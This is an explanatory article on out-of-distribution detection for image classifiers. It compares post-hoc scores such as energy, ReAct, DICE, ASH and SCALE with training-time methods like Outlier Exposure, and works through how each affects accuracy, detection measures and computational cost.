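# Accuracy and detection in out-of-distribution detectors: measuring the trade-off and judging a Pareto frontier

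## What an out-of-distribution detector does, and three costs called a trade-off

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a test that runs alongside a classifier and flags inputs unlike the classifier's training data. A classifier needs one because it otherwise assigns every input to one of its known categories. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, for example, returns one of them whatever the image shows. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier that, without a detector, labels a user's selfie as a dish. Their other example is a car's driving system that should hand control back to the driver when it meets an object absent from its training data.

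Inputs from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and in most of this literature an input's class determines whether it is ID or out-of-distribution (OOD). A blurred photograph of a dog is still ID for a classifier that knows dogs, while a sharp photograph of a tractor is OOD if the classifier has no tractor class. Researchers call a change in how inputs look *covariate shift* if the classes stay the same, and they call the arrival of new classes *semantic shift*. Yang and colleagues allow for exceptions such as medical imaging, where a developer may want the model to refuse any input that differs at all from its training data. Open-set recognition, a neighbouring field, has nearly the same task but a different test. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes it as training on some of a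 dataset's classes and then testing on all of them.

The system must spot inputs of unknown classes and correctly label those of known classes. Yang and colleagues include the second requirement in their definition of the task, writing that detection should not harm ID classification. Whether a detector meets that requirement, and what "harm" means, depends on which of several quite different losses one counts.

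### One image, from pixels to a decision

ResNet-50 is a common image network, trained in this example on ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The network takes in a photograph as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels and transforms it layer by layer. The second-to-last (penultimate) layer outputs 2,048 numbers, the *features* of the image. The final layer computes 1,000 weighted sums of those features, one per class. These sums are the *logits*, and the class with the largest logit is the predicted label.

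The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one. Writing f_i for the logit of class i:

p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Softmax never changes the label. The class with the largest logit also has the largest softmax value, because the exponential preserves order and all 1,000 classes share the same denominator.

A detector adds two steps. It computes a single number for the image, the detection score, and compares it with a threshold. If the score reaches the threshold, the system accepts the image and outputs the label. Otherwise, it rejects the image as OOD and hands it to a person or a fallback. The network the detector attaches to is called the *base model*.

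Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, set the detector's threshold using only ID data, at a level that lets a high fraction of ID inputs through. This is convenient because nobody knows before deployment which unfamiliar inputs will turn up.

### Two scores that come straight from the logits

The oldest standard score is the largest softmax value, the maximum softmax probability:

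MSP(x) = max_i p_i

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability as a detection score after observing that it tends to be higher for correctly classified images than for OOD ones. The score is a poor measure of confidence. When they fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the mean softmax probability of the predicted digit was 91%. But a detector only needs to rank images, and real digits usually scored higher than the noise, so the score still separated the two fairly well.

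Liu and colleagues proposed a replacement, the energy score. With the temperature parameter at its default of 1, the energy of an input is

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(f_j)

and the detection score is −E(x), so that ID inputs get higher values. The relation between the two scores takes one line. Taking the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability gives

log MSP(x) = f_max − log Σ_j exp(f_j) = f_max + E(x)

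where f_max is the largest logit. Softmax therefore measures only how far the top logit stands above the others, and its absolute height drops out. An image with logits 10, 2 and 1 and an image with logits 5, −3 and −4 have identical softmax values (the top one is above 99.9% in both), yet their energy scores are about 10 and 5. Training on labelled data tends to push the logits of familiar images up, so the height carries information.

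Liu and colleagues show this with two real images, one from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and one from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. A network trained on CIFAR-10 gave them similar softmax scores, 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. By the identity above, nearly all of the gap in energy comes from the difference between the images' top logits.

Neither the softmax score nor the energy score can change a label. The network's label is the class with the largest logit. The detector computes a separate score from the same logits, and that score never goes back into the network. As expected, the CIFAR-10 classifier in Liu and colleagues' results had a test error of 5.16% with either score.

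### Measuring the classifier and the detector

ID accuracy is the share of all ID test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. It is measured before the system rejects any inputs, so it does not depend on the threshold.

The usual measure of detection is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The area under it is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, an interpretation Hendrycks and Gimpel also give. An AUROC of 50% is chance, and 100% is perfect separation.

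Suppose four ID inputs score 9, 7, 6 and 3, and three OOD inputs score 5, 2 and 1. There are 4 × 3 = 12 ways to pair an ID input with an OOD input. The ID input scores higher in every pair except the one that matches the ID score of 3 with the OOD score of 5, so the AUROC is 11/12, or 91.7%.

A deployed system uses one threshold, but AUROC doesn't measure performance at any particular threshold. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only four ID inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all four, which requires lowering the threshold to 3. The system then also accepts the OOD input that scores 5, so the FPR95 is one in three. A single low-scoring ID input determined that threshold, so FPR95 is sensitive to the lowest ID scores in a way that AUROC is not.

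FPR95 and AUROC can rank the same two detectors differently on real data. When Liu and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 classifier against Textures, a set of close-up surface photographs, switching from softmax to energy improved FPR95 from 59.28% to 52.79% but worsened AUROC from 88.50% to 85.22%. Averaged over their six OOD sets, FPR95 improved by 18 points and AUROC by only one. A paper that reports only one of these measures may be omitting the less favorable result.

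The name FPR95 can also refer to two different quantities. Most of the papers here count ID inputs as the positive class, as Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) do in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* when they define the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) count OOD inputs as positive in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark of detection methods. Swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves AUROC unchanged but changes FPR@95. Read literally, their FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs rejected when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. This is a sensible measure, but it does not belong in the same column as FPR95 in the sense above.

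Both measures also leave out how often OOD inputs arrive. A detector has the same AUROC whether half of its inputs are OOD or one in ten thousand, and Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is not ideal when the two groups differ greatly in size.

### Near and far

Any detection figure depends on which OOD inputs the testers chose. Testers usually divide these into near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD inputs, which do not. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD sets because both show specific objects, like CIFAR-10. Their far-OOD sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

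The line between near-OOD and far-OOD is less firm than it sounds. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, defined near-OOD sets as having only semantic shift and far-OOD sets as also having obvious covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues found it hard to say which categories are semantically close to ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, so they grouped the ImageNet test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. The claim that near-OOD is harder is therefore partly true by construction on ImageNet.

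The division still matters when choosing a score. On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues report these AUROC values:

| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.02% | 85.23% |
| Energy | 75.89% | 89.47% |

Energy performs better by more than four points on far-OOD inputs but has no advantage on near-OOD ones. For a food classifier, selfies are far-OOD and unfamiliar dishes are near-OOD, so the relevant column depends on which inputs the user expects.

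### Adding a detector, or training for one

Both scores above are *post-hoc* methods, which a developer adds to an existing classifier without retraining it. Yang and colleagues point out that retraining can be prohibitively expensive in production, which explains much of these methods' appeal. Training-time methods change how the classifier learns. They may alter the loss function, add a branch to the network that estimates confidence, or show the network outliers during training so that it learns to respond to them differently (called outlier exposure).

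A training-time method produces a new classifier with its own accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet-1K results, such methods range from 72.81% to 76.55%, compared with 76.18% for the standard network. The softmax and energy scores, which are post-hoc methods, leave accuracy unchanged. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) lists preserved in-distribution (ID) accuracy among the attractions of post-hoc methods, but some of them can change it, depending on how they are used.

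### Three losses under one name

Some post-hoc detectors alter the features inside the network, or prune its weights, to move the scores of ID and OOD inputs further apart. ReAct, for example, caps unusually large feature values. If the system also takes its label from the altered computation, some labels change, and more of them go from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022) report in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that ReAct lowers ImageNet accuracy from 76.13% to 73.75% in this single-path use. That is about 1,190 fewer correct labels over the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. The threshold doesn't affect this loss, because the labels are already wrong before the system decides whether to accept an input.

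Two-path use avoids this loss by taking the score from the modified computation and the label from the unmodified one. Liang and colleagues describe this for their detector, ODIN, which scores a slightly altered copy of each image. Once ODIN accepts an image, they run the original through the network and use that prediction as the label. Zhang and colleagues report the same 76.18% accuracy for every post-hoc method they tested on ImageNet-1K, including ReAct. That is the unmodified network's accuracy, and it applies to ReAct only if the labels come from a separate, unmodified path. It does not contradict the 73.75%, because the two figures describe different uses of ReAct.

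Rejection causes a loss of another kind, and no second path removes it. When the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, it rejects the other 5%, even if the detector has not changed a single label. Consider Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier on the 10,000 images of the test set. It labels 9,484 correctly, and at this threshold the system turns away 500. If rejection had nothing to do with correctness, about 474 of those 500 would have had the right label. The real number is probably lower, because wrong predictions tend to score low too: Hendrycks and Gimpel found that on a CIFAR-10 network of their own, the maximum softmax probability ranked a correct prediction above an incorrect one 93% of the time. Turning away an image that the classifier would have mislabelled is hardly a loss. Still, some correct answers never reach the user, and ID accuracy does not register them, since it counts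 labels before rejection. (Measures of the whole system, such as the share of inputs it accepts and the error rate among them, do.)

The operator partly controls how many ID inputs the detector rejects by setting the threshold. Raising it rejects more OOD inputs but also more ID ones. With a better score, the detector accepts fewer OOD inputs while rejecting the same share of ID inputs. In Liu and colleagues' results, with 5% of ID inputs rejected, the average share of OOD inputs accepted fell from 51.04% with the softmax score to 33.01% with the energy score. As long as the two groups' scores overlap, any threshold will reject some ID inputs or accept some OOD ones.

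"Trade-off" can also refer to an effect of how a classifier is trained, before any detector is attached. Developers can make a classifier more accurate in many ways, such as blending training images together or training for longer, and these may help or hurt a detector attached later. Krumpl and colleagues collected 56 ResNet-50 models that had been trained on ImageNet with different recipes, none designed for detection, and ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each. Average AUROC tended to rise with accuracy up to the standard network's 76.19%, then drifted slightly downward above that level. The downward correlation (−0.08) is too weak to show that greater accuracy worsens detection. The study compares different base models, so its results do not mean that an operator who attaches a detector to a given model will lose anything.

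These losses call for different responses. An operator can avoid changed labels by taking them from the unmodified network, and can adjust the number of rejected ID inputs by moving the threshold or finding a better score. The effect of the training recipe is a reason to test the detector on the base model the operator intends to use. "No loss of accuracy" in a paper's abstract usually refers only to the labels, and the detector may still reject one ID input in twenty.

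### Two wishes

Djurisic and colleagues say an ideal detector should not make the classifier worse at its original task, and should not need a "cumbersome parallel setup" that handles classification and detection separately. The first requirement restates the clause in Yang and colleagues' definition. The second is about engineering, and it rules out the easy workaround that Liang and colleagues used. How much weight it deserves depends on how much computation the extra path needs, which varies a good deal with where in the network the modification happens.

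Both wishes concern changed labels, not the ID inputs that a threshold rejects. The plain energy score already satisfies both, since it is computed from the network's ordinary output and leaves every label unchanged, but it detects less well. In Djurisic and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, averaged over four OOD sets, the energy score reached an AUROC of 86.17% and ReAct reached 92.95%. That gap of nearly seven points is why people alter the features, and why Djurisic and colleagues speak of a Pareto frontier. A method is on the frontier if no other method in the comparison is at least as good on both accuracy and detection and better on one of them.

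## Changing activations after training, or running a second path

Most of the detectors that beat the plain energy score do their work at the very end of the network, where 2,048 features turn into 1,000 logits. For each class c the final layer computes

f_c = w_c · h + b_c

Here h is the list of features, w_c holds the weights that connect those features to class c, and b_c is the bias, which is the same for every image. ReAct, ASH and SCALE change h, while DICE changes the weights. All four then compute the energy score from the new logits. ODIN, an older method, changes the image and uses a softmax score.

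### Clipping large features: ReAct

On ImageNet photographs, the features of a ResNet-50 all have roughly the same average value. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, found that this stops being true on photographs from iNaturalist, a nature collection from which they used only categories absent from ImageNet. There the averages varied widely, and some features shot far above the rest. These peaks feed into the logits and raise the energy score, so an unfamiliar image can look familiar. ReAct cuts them off at a ceiling c:

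h̄_i = min(h_i, c)

Sun and colleagues set c so that 90% of feature values on ID images fall below it, which gives c = 1.00 on this network. On iNaturalist, FPR95 dropped from 55.72% to 20.38%.

Clipping also removes something from ID images, so it helps only if it removes more from OOD ones. Suppose a feature follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, with negative values set to zero (the network's ReLU step does this). The average amount that the ceiling removes is then

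σ φ(d) − (c − μ) [1 − Φ(d)], with d = (c − μ)/σ

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. With μ = 0.5 and c = 1, this comes to 0.042 if σ is 0.5 and 0.198 if σ is 1. Doubling the spread makes the ceiling remove almost five times as much. Skew has a similar effect. In Sun and colleagues' formula for skewed features, a moderate skew towards high values raises the 0.042 to 0.137 with no change in σ. OOD features are both more spread out and more skewed, so they lose more.

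The derivation assumes the skew based on observation. Sun and colleagues partly explain it by batch normalization, which subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, both estimated on the training images. These statistics don't fit OOD images. When they recomputed the statistics on a batch of iNaturalist images, the peaks disappeared and AUROC rose from 89.95% to 99.59%, compared with 96.22% for ReAct. This can't be done in deployment because it requires a batch of images already known to be OOD. Batch normalization also can't be the whole explanation, since a network with weight normalization, which uses no such statistics, showed the same peaks. ReAct helped on that network too.

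### Dropping weights: DICE

Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, left the features alone and removed weights from the final layer. They first measured how much each feature contributes to each class, on average over the training images:

V_ic = average of (w_ic × h_i)

A ResNet-50 has 2,048 × 1,000 of these contributions. DICE keeps the weights with the k largest and sets all others to zero. With M_ic equal to 1 for a kept weight and 0 otherwise, the new logit is

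f_c = Σ_i M_ic w_ic h_i + b_c

The idea is that a familiar class relies on a small share of the features, and the rest contribute almost nothing on ID images. An OOD image activates many of the others, each adding noise to the logit. If the contributions are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, so dropping t of them lowers the logit's variance by σ_1² + … + σ_t². OOD scores then bunch more tightly and overlap less with ID scores. Real contributions are not fully independent, and Sun and Li give a version with covariances. The ID scores also tighten. The two groups still need to stay apart, and on a CIFAR-100 network they did. The average gap between the top logits of ID and OOD images was 6.67 with all weights kept and between 7.28 and 8.04 with 10% to 90% of them removed.

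Detection depends heavily on which weights are dropped. On ImageNet, the plain energy score has an FPR95 of 58.41%. Dropping 70% of the weights at random worsened it to 76.28%. Dropping the 70% closest to zero improved it slightly, to 52.81%, while DICE dropped the same number and reached 34.75%. Sun and Li attribute the difference to large negative weights, which remain when the weights closest to zero are dropped and still add noise to the logits.

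### Pruning and rescaling: ASH and SCALE

ASH works on the small features rather than the large ones. It takes the features of a single image, finds their p-th percentile, and sets everything below it to zero. Djurisic and colleagues tried three treatments for the features that remain:

- ASH-P leaves them as they are.
- ASH-B sets them all to one constant, the sum of the original features divided by the number of features left.
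- ASH-S multiplies them all by exp(r), where r = Q/Q_p, the sum of all features divided by the sum of those left after pruning.

Since no feature is negative, r is at least 1 and the factor exp(r) is at least 2.72. SCALE, from Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*, keeps the factor and throws out the pruning:

h̄_i = exp(r) × h_i, for every i

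It still uses the percentile, but only to compute r.

The factor r is large when an image's features are fairly even and small when a few peaks hold most of the total. Take two made-up images with four features each. The familiar one has 3, 3, 2 and 2, and the unfamiliar one has 5, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which is the peaked pattern that ReAct exploits. If the smaller half goes, r is 10/6 for the familiar image and 7/6 for the unfamiliar one, and the factors are 5.3 and 3.2. The sum of the features serves as a crude stand-in for the height of the logits:

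| Treatment | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 | 1.4 |
| ReAct, ceiling at 3 | 10 | 5 | 2.0 |
| ASH-P, smaller half pruned | 6 | 6 | 1.0 |
| ASH-S | 31.8 | 19.3 | 1.6 |
| SCALE | 52.9 | 22.5 | 2.4 |

Xu and colleagues make essentially this argument. They model the features as normal distributions cut off at zero and prove that if ID features have a higher ratio of mean to standard deviation than OOD features, then r is larger for ID images over some range of percentiles. Scaling then increases the separation between the two groups, while pruning reduces it by removing a larger share of the activation from ID images.

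The part about scaling is well supported on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, where ASH-S detects better than ASH-P at any given level of pruning. The exponential also helps. Djurisic and colleagues found that scaling by r instead of exp(r) lowered AUROC from 95.12% to 92.31%.

The part about pruning is less well supported. Xu and colleagues found that pruning alone steadily lowered AUROC as they removed more, but Djurisic and colleagues found that removing the lowest 60% of features raised it from 86.17% to 89.04%. The two studies used different OOD test sets. The toy sums also ignore the weights, and small features may well add noise to the logits of the kind that DICE removes. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, checked the condition in the proof on the four main setups of the OpenOOD benchmark. It failed in three of them, and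 in those three pruning separated in-distribution from OOD inputs better than scaling did for a wide range of percentiles. On their CIFAR-10 network, SCALE detected worse than plain energy (85.18% against 90.00%). So the explanation holds where its assumption holds, and an operator needs some OOD data to check that assumption.

### Changing the image: ODIN

ODIN modifies the softmax score in two ways. First, it divides every logit by a temperature T before applying softmax. Liang and colleagues used values as high as 1,000. At T = 1,000, the score depends almost entirely on how far the top logit is above the average of all logits, and it hardly matters how close the second-highest logit is.

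ODIN also nudges each pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score S of the predicted class:

x̃ = x + ε sign(∇_x log S(x))

To a first approximation, log S rises by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes over all pixels. Liang and colleagues observed that the nudge tends to raise S more for ID images than for OOD images, which widens the gap between them. On a CIFAR-10 network tested against crops from Tiny ImageNet, FPR95 fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. The gain was far smaller on ImageNet, where Sun and colleagues reported an average FPR95 of 56.48% for ODIN, 58.41% for plain energy and 31.43% for ReAct.

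### Why labels flip

A network with two features and two classes is enough to show how these edits change labels. In this example, class A has weights (1, 0), class B has weights (0.5, 1.2), and neither has a bias.

| Features | Logit of A | Logit of B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), original | 3 | 2.7 | A |
| (1, 1), after clipping at 1 | 1 | 1.7 | B |
| (2, 1.5), original | 2 | 2.8 | B |
| (2, 0), after pruning the smaller feature | 2 | 1 | A |

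Clipping hurts class A, which relies entirely on the large feature, and pruning hurts class B, which gets most of its support from the smaller one. DICE can also change the label, by removing weights. If the average ID features are (2, 1), the contributions are 2 and 0 for A, and 1 and 1.2 for B. Keeping only the weights with the two largest contributions removes B's weight of 0.5. An image with features (2, 1.5) then gets logits of 2 for A and 1.8 for B, so its label changes from B to A.

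A small edit to the activations can change the predicted label only when the top two logits are close. Some of these changes correct a wrong label. But training fitted the final layer's weights to the unedited features, so a substantial edit lowers accuracy overall.

Multiplying all the features by the same positive number, by contrast, keeps the logits in the same order if there are no biases, because it multiplies every logit by that number. Djurisic and colleagues use this in a footnote to explain why ASH-P and ASH-S have exactly the same accuracy, but they go too far when they write that scaling the logits "does not affect a model's softmax output". Scaling changes the probabilities, though not the predicted label. For the image with features (3, 1), pruning half the features would make r equal to 4/3 and the scaling factor 3.79. Scaling both features by that factor raises the softmax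 probability of A from 57% to 76%. This matters to any system that shows the probability to a user or passes it to another program. The paper's own design also implies that scaling changes the model's output, since scaling could not help detection if it left the score unchanged.

The argument has another gap because Xu and colleagues' formula scales the features but not the bias b_c. Suppose class B has a bias of 0.5. The image with features (3, 1) then has logits of 3 for A and 3.2 for B, so the label is B. After scaling by 3.79, the logits are 11.4 and 10.7, and the label changes to A. Xu and colleagues write that accuracy is "guaranteed to stay the same", but this is strictly true only if the biases are all equal or are scaled too. In practice the effect seems negligible, since they report 76.18% accuracy on ImageNet both with and without SCALE, and even a handful of net changes would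 show at that precision. In the same table, ReAct has an accuracy of 75.58% and ASH-S has 75.51%.

### How much accuracy goes, by strength and by layer

ASH shows how the loss grows, because one setting controls how much it removes. Djurisic and colleagues applied it to the last features of a ResNet-50 and measured accuracy on the ImageNet validation set. These figures hold for both ASH-P and ASH-S:

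| Features pruned | Features left (about) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,048 | 76.13% |
| 65% | 717 | 76.01% |
| 90% | 205 | 74.98% |
| 99% | 20 | 64.98% |

Removing two-thirds of the features results in a net loss of 60 correct labels out of 50,000. Removing 90%, the setting with the best detection, loses about 575. Perhaps the most surprising result is in the last row, where about 20 numbers per image are still enough to pick the right one of 1,000 classes nearly two times in three.

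Djurisic and colleagues also replaced the features left after pruning with random values between 0 and 10. With 90% of features pruned, accuracy was still 73.51%. The final layer seems to depend mostly on which features are large, and much less on their exact sizes.

That helps explain why ASH-B behaves the other way round, with accuracy rising as pruning increases from 50% and peaking somewhere between 80% and 90%. ASH-B sets every feature it keeps to the same value, so the only information left is which features it kept. With no pruning, all 2,048 features are identical for every image, and the classes come out in the same order each time, biases aside. In the two-class network above, features (v, v) give A a logit of v and B a logit of 1.7v, so the answer is always B. Light pruning still flattens hundreds of features whose sizes carried information. Heavier pruning flattens fewer and leaves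 a more informative pattern, but accuracy falls once it starts to remove features that the classifier needs.

Where the edit happens matters even more than its strength. ResNet-50 groups its layers into four blocks, and Djurisic and colleagues also tried ASH at the end of each one, pruning 90% every time:

| Placement | Version | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st block | ASH-P | 28.57% | 59.46% |
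| 2nd block | ASH-P | 62.78% | 81.45% |
| 3rd block | ASH-P | 75.36% | 85.83% |
| 3rd block | ASH-S | 5.21% | 41.39% |
| 4th block | ASH-S | 75.83% | 92.11% |
| Last features | ASH-S | 74.98% | 95.12% |
| No ASH | – | 76.13% | 86.17% |

At the third block, pruning alone does little harm to the labels, but adding the scaling factor lowers accuracy from 75% to 5%. One block later, the same factor is harmless. The difference probably comes from the layers that follow. After the fourth block, the network only applies a ReLU, averages over the image and runs the final layer. A positive factor carries through all of these steps, except that it doesn't scale the biases. After the third block, many layers still add fixed constants, mainly through batch normalization. If such a layer subtracts 2 before a ReLU, inputs of 3 and 1 become 1 and 0. If the inputs are first multiplied by four, the results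 are 10 and 2. A feature that was off is now on, and the later layers receive a pattern that did not occur in training. The rule that scaling preserves labels therefore applies only at the end of the network.

### What a second path costs

Two-path use avoids all of this accuracy loss because the label comes from the unedited features. Sun and colleagues point out that ReAct then has exactly the accuracy of the unmodified network. Sun and Li say the same of DICE and call the overhead "minimal".

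ReAct, DICE and ASH (in its usual position) change nothing before the final layer, so the second path only has to run that layer again. In a ResNet-50, this takes 2,048 × 1,000, or about 2 million, multiply-adds. Adding up the network's standard layers gives about 4.1 billion for one image of 224 by 224 pixels, so the second path adds about 0.05% to the computation, and the system can skip it for every image it rejects. ReAct and ASH need almost no extra memory because both paths use the same weights. DICE needs the original weights plus a record of which ones to ignore.

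SCALE needs even less computation. Its logits can be calculated from the ordinary ones as exp(r) × (f_c − b_c) + b_c, which takes a few thousand operations, so a system that uses SCALE has both sets with almost no extra computation. Taking the label from the ordinary logits then resolves the worry about biases.

Edits further back are another matter, because everything after them has to run twice. By the same layer count, a second path costs this much extra:

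- about 0.8 billion multiply-adds, or 20%, for an edit at the end of the third block
- about 2.3 billion, or 56%, at the end of the second
- about 3.3 billion, or 81%, at the end of the first

This hardly matters for ASH in practice, because ASH detects worse than the plain energy score at the placements where the second path needs a lot of compute.

ODIN runs the network on the original image, does a backward pass to find the gradient with respect to each pixel, and runs the network again on the altered image. The backward pass takes roughly as much computation as a forward pass, so the total is about three times that of plain classification, or some 8 billion extra multiply-adds. Keeping the original labels adds no computation, because the first run, which ODIN needs anyway, already produces them. A separate detector network also adds computation and never changes the labels. If it is as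 large as the classifier, it doubles the computation.

### When "cumbersome" is a fair word

Djurisic and colleagues' objection to a "cumbersome parallel setup" applies fairly to a separate detector network, which someone has to train, store, and update when the classifier's classes change. It also applies fairly to ODIN, where the burden comes from running the detection. ODIN triples the computation and needs gradients at the time of use, but much deployment software and hardware supports only forward passes.

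An operator gains little by refusing to run the final layer a second time. With ASH-S at 90% pruning, the single path saves 0.05% of the computation but loses about 575 correct labels in 50,000. An operator who knew this would be unlikely to choose it. The single path isn't much simpler to engineer either, because both options require access to the network's internal features to edit them. An operator who can see only the final logits can't use ReAct or ASH.

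A single path still has advantages. The label and the score come from the same logits, so they can't conflict. With two paths and a softmax score, the system may accept an image because the edited network is confident in class B and then output class A. The energy score mostly avoids this problem because it sums over all classes. A single path is also easier to describe and audit. The papers don't mention it, but two paths have a practical advantage too, because an operator can retune or replace the detector without changing any predicted labels, so a classifier that has passed its own tests doesn't need to pass them again.

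### Later methods that leave labels alone

Research after SCALE has mostly tried to improve detection without changing the predicted labels. *AdaSCALE* (2025) traces the development from ASH, which slightly reduces accuracy, through SCALE to a 2024 method called LTS. LTS computes its factor from the features but multiplies the logits by it directly. This scales the biases too, so the order of the classes can't change, and the guarantee that Xu and colleagues claimed for SCALE becomes exact. *AdaSCALE* itself makes the scaling adapt to the input, and work on scaling has continued with *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). Any method in this family that multiplies all of an image's logits by one positive number preserves the label, whereas one that multiplies the features by that number can change it, but only because the biases aren't scaled.

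The factor r has its own weakness in newer networks. Guglielmo and Masana list ten of the best ImageNet models, and in eight of them the last features can be negative. Positive and negative features may then nearly cancel in the sum Q, so r can fall below 1 or even below zero and no longer measures how peaked the features are. Detection then fails, though the labels don't change because exp(r) is always positive.

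Guglielmo and Masana's own method, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), starts with a set of ID images. It sorts each image's features by size and averages the sorted lists, which gives a typical largest value, a typical second-largest value, and so on. It then replaces a new image's largest feature with the typical largest value, its second-largest with the typical second-largest, and so on. Every image ends up with the same set of values, and only their arrangement can differ. This removes an OOD image's strange peaks, much as ReAct does, and raises unusually low features. RAS uses no sums or percentiles and has no threshold to tune, whereas ASH and SCALE usually need some OOD data to choose their percentile.

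The accuracy claim for RAS is weaker than the one for scaling. Guglielmo and Masana say only that RAS preserves accuracy "empirically", and the method can change a label. In the two-class network, suppose the typical values are 3 and 1. An image with features (2, 1.5) belongs to class B, but RAS turns its features into (3, 1), and the label becomes A. How often this happens depends on the network and the images, so a good result on one test set may not hold on another. As with ReAct, an operator can be certain of keeping the original labels by running the final layer a second time on the original features.

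## Training a classifier to detect, and what it costs in accuracy

All the methods so far use the features of a network trained only to classify. Training for detection changes those features and can greatly improve detection. On CIFAR-10, one such method reduces the share of OOD inputs accepted from one in three to about one in thirty. But this training can also change the labels the network assigns, and the operator can no longer avoid that by taking the label from the unedited features, because the new network has none. To keep the original labels, the operator would have to keep the old network and run it as well.

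### Two losses, one set of weights

Most of these methods minimize a sum of two losses:

L = L_cls + λ L_det

L_cls is the classification loss, usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class. L_det is a detection loss, which is low when familiar and unfamiliar inputs get clearly different outputs. The weight λ sets how much the detection loss counts. Both losses depend on the same network weights, so a training step that lowers one can raise the other.

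A network with a single adjustable weight θ shows what λ does. Suppose the classification loss is θ², which is lowest at 0, and the detection loss is (θ − 1)², which is lowest at 1. The sum is then lowest at θ = λ/(1 + λ):

| λ | θ | Classification loss | Detection loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

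Each λ gives one compromise between classification and detection, and together these compromises trace a curve. At λ = 0.1, the detection loss has already fallen by 17%, while the classification loss has barely risen. This pattern is quite general for small λ. The classification loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises only in proportion to λ², while the detection loss falls in proportion to λ.

Unlike this example, real networks have millions of weights, so the two aims need not conflict if different weights can serve them. The curve also describes losses on the training data, whereas users care about accuracy on new data. A second loss can improve that accuracy by keeping the network from fitting its training set too closely. Tracing the curve takes a lot of computation because every value of λ needs its own training run.

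### Outlier Exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed showing the network outliers during training, in the hope that it would also learn to recognize kinds it had never seen. For a classifier with k classes and the softmax score, their detection loss on an outlier is

L_det = −(1/k) Σ_i log p_i

The loss on outliers is lowest when each of the k classes gets the same probability, 1/k, so the network learns to be confident on ID images and to spread its probability evenly on outliers.

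Their outliers for the CIFAR networks came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs from the web. They fine-tuned a trained network for ten more passes over the ID training set, with λ = 0.5. Average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 the classification error rose from 5.16% to 5.27%, or 11 more mistakes on 10,000 test images. The increase is small partly because they chose λ so that the effect on accuracy would be negligible. When they instead trained a network from scratch with outliers, the error fell to 4.26%, below that of the ordinary network, and detection improved further. They preferred fine-tuning because it takes less time and sometimes less memory.

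Techapanurak, Dang and Okatani (2021), in *Bridging In- and Out-of-distribution Samples for Their Better Discriminability*, measured the cost on more datasets, using the same source of outliers and averaging over five training runs. The table gives ID accuracy for two types of network:

| Training data | DenseNet, standard | DenseNet, with outliers | Wide ResNet, standard | Wide ResNet, with outliers |
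|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.13% | 94.99% | 95.54% | 95.79% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.94% | 75.93% | 79.28% | 76.58% |
| SVHN | 96.36% | 96.49% | 96.67% | 96.69% |
| Food-101 | 42.42% | 46.88% | 44.92% | 45.00% |

The loss of 2.7 points on CIFAR-100 is far too large to be chance, since accuracy varied by only about 0.3 points between runs. Yet the DenseNet gained more than four points on food photographs from Food-101, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Outlier Exposure's effect on accuracy therefore depends on the data and the network. It probably depends on the training schedule too, because a CIFAR-100 network that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned with the same method lost only 0.26 points.

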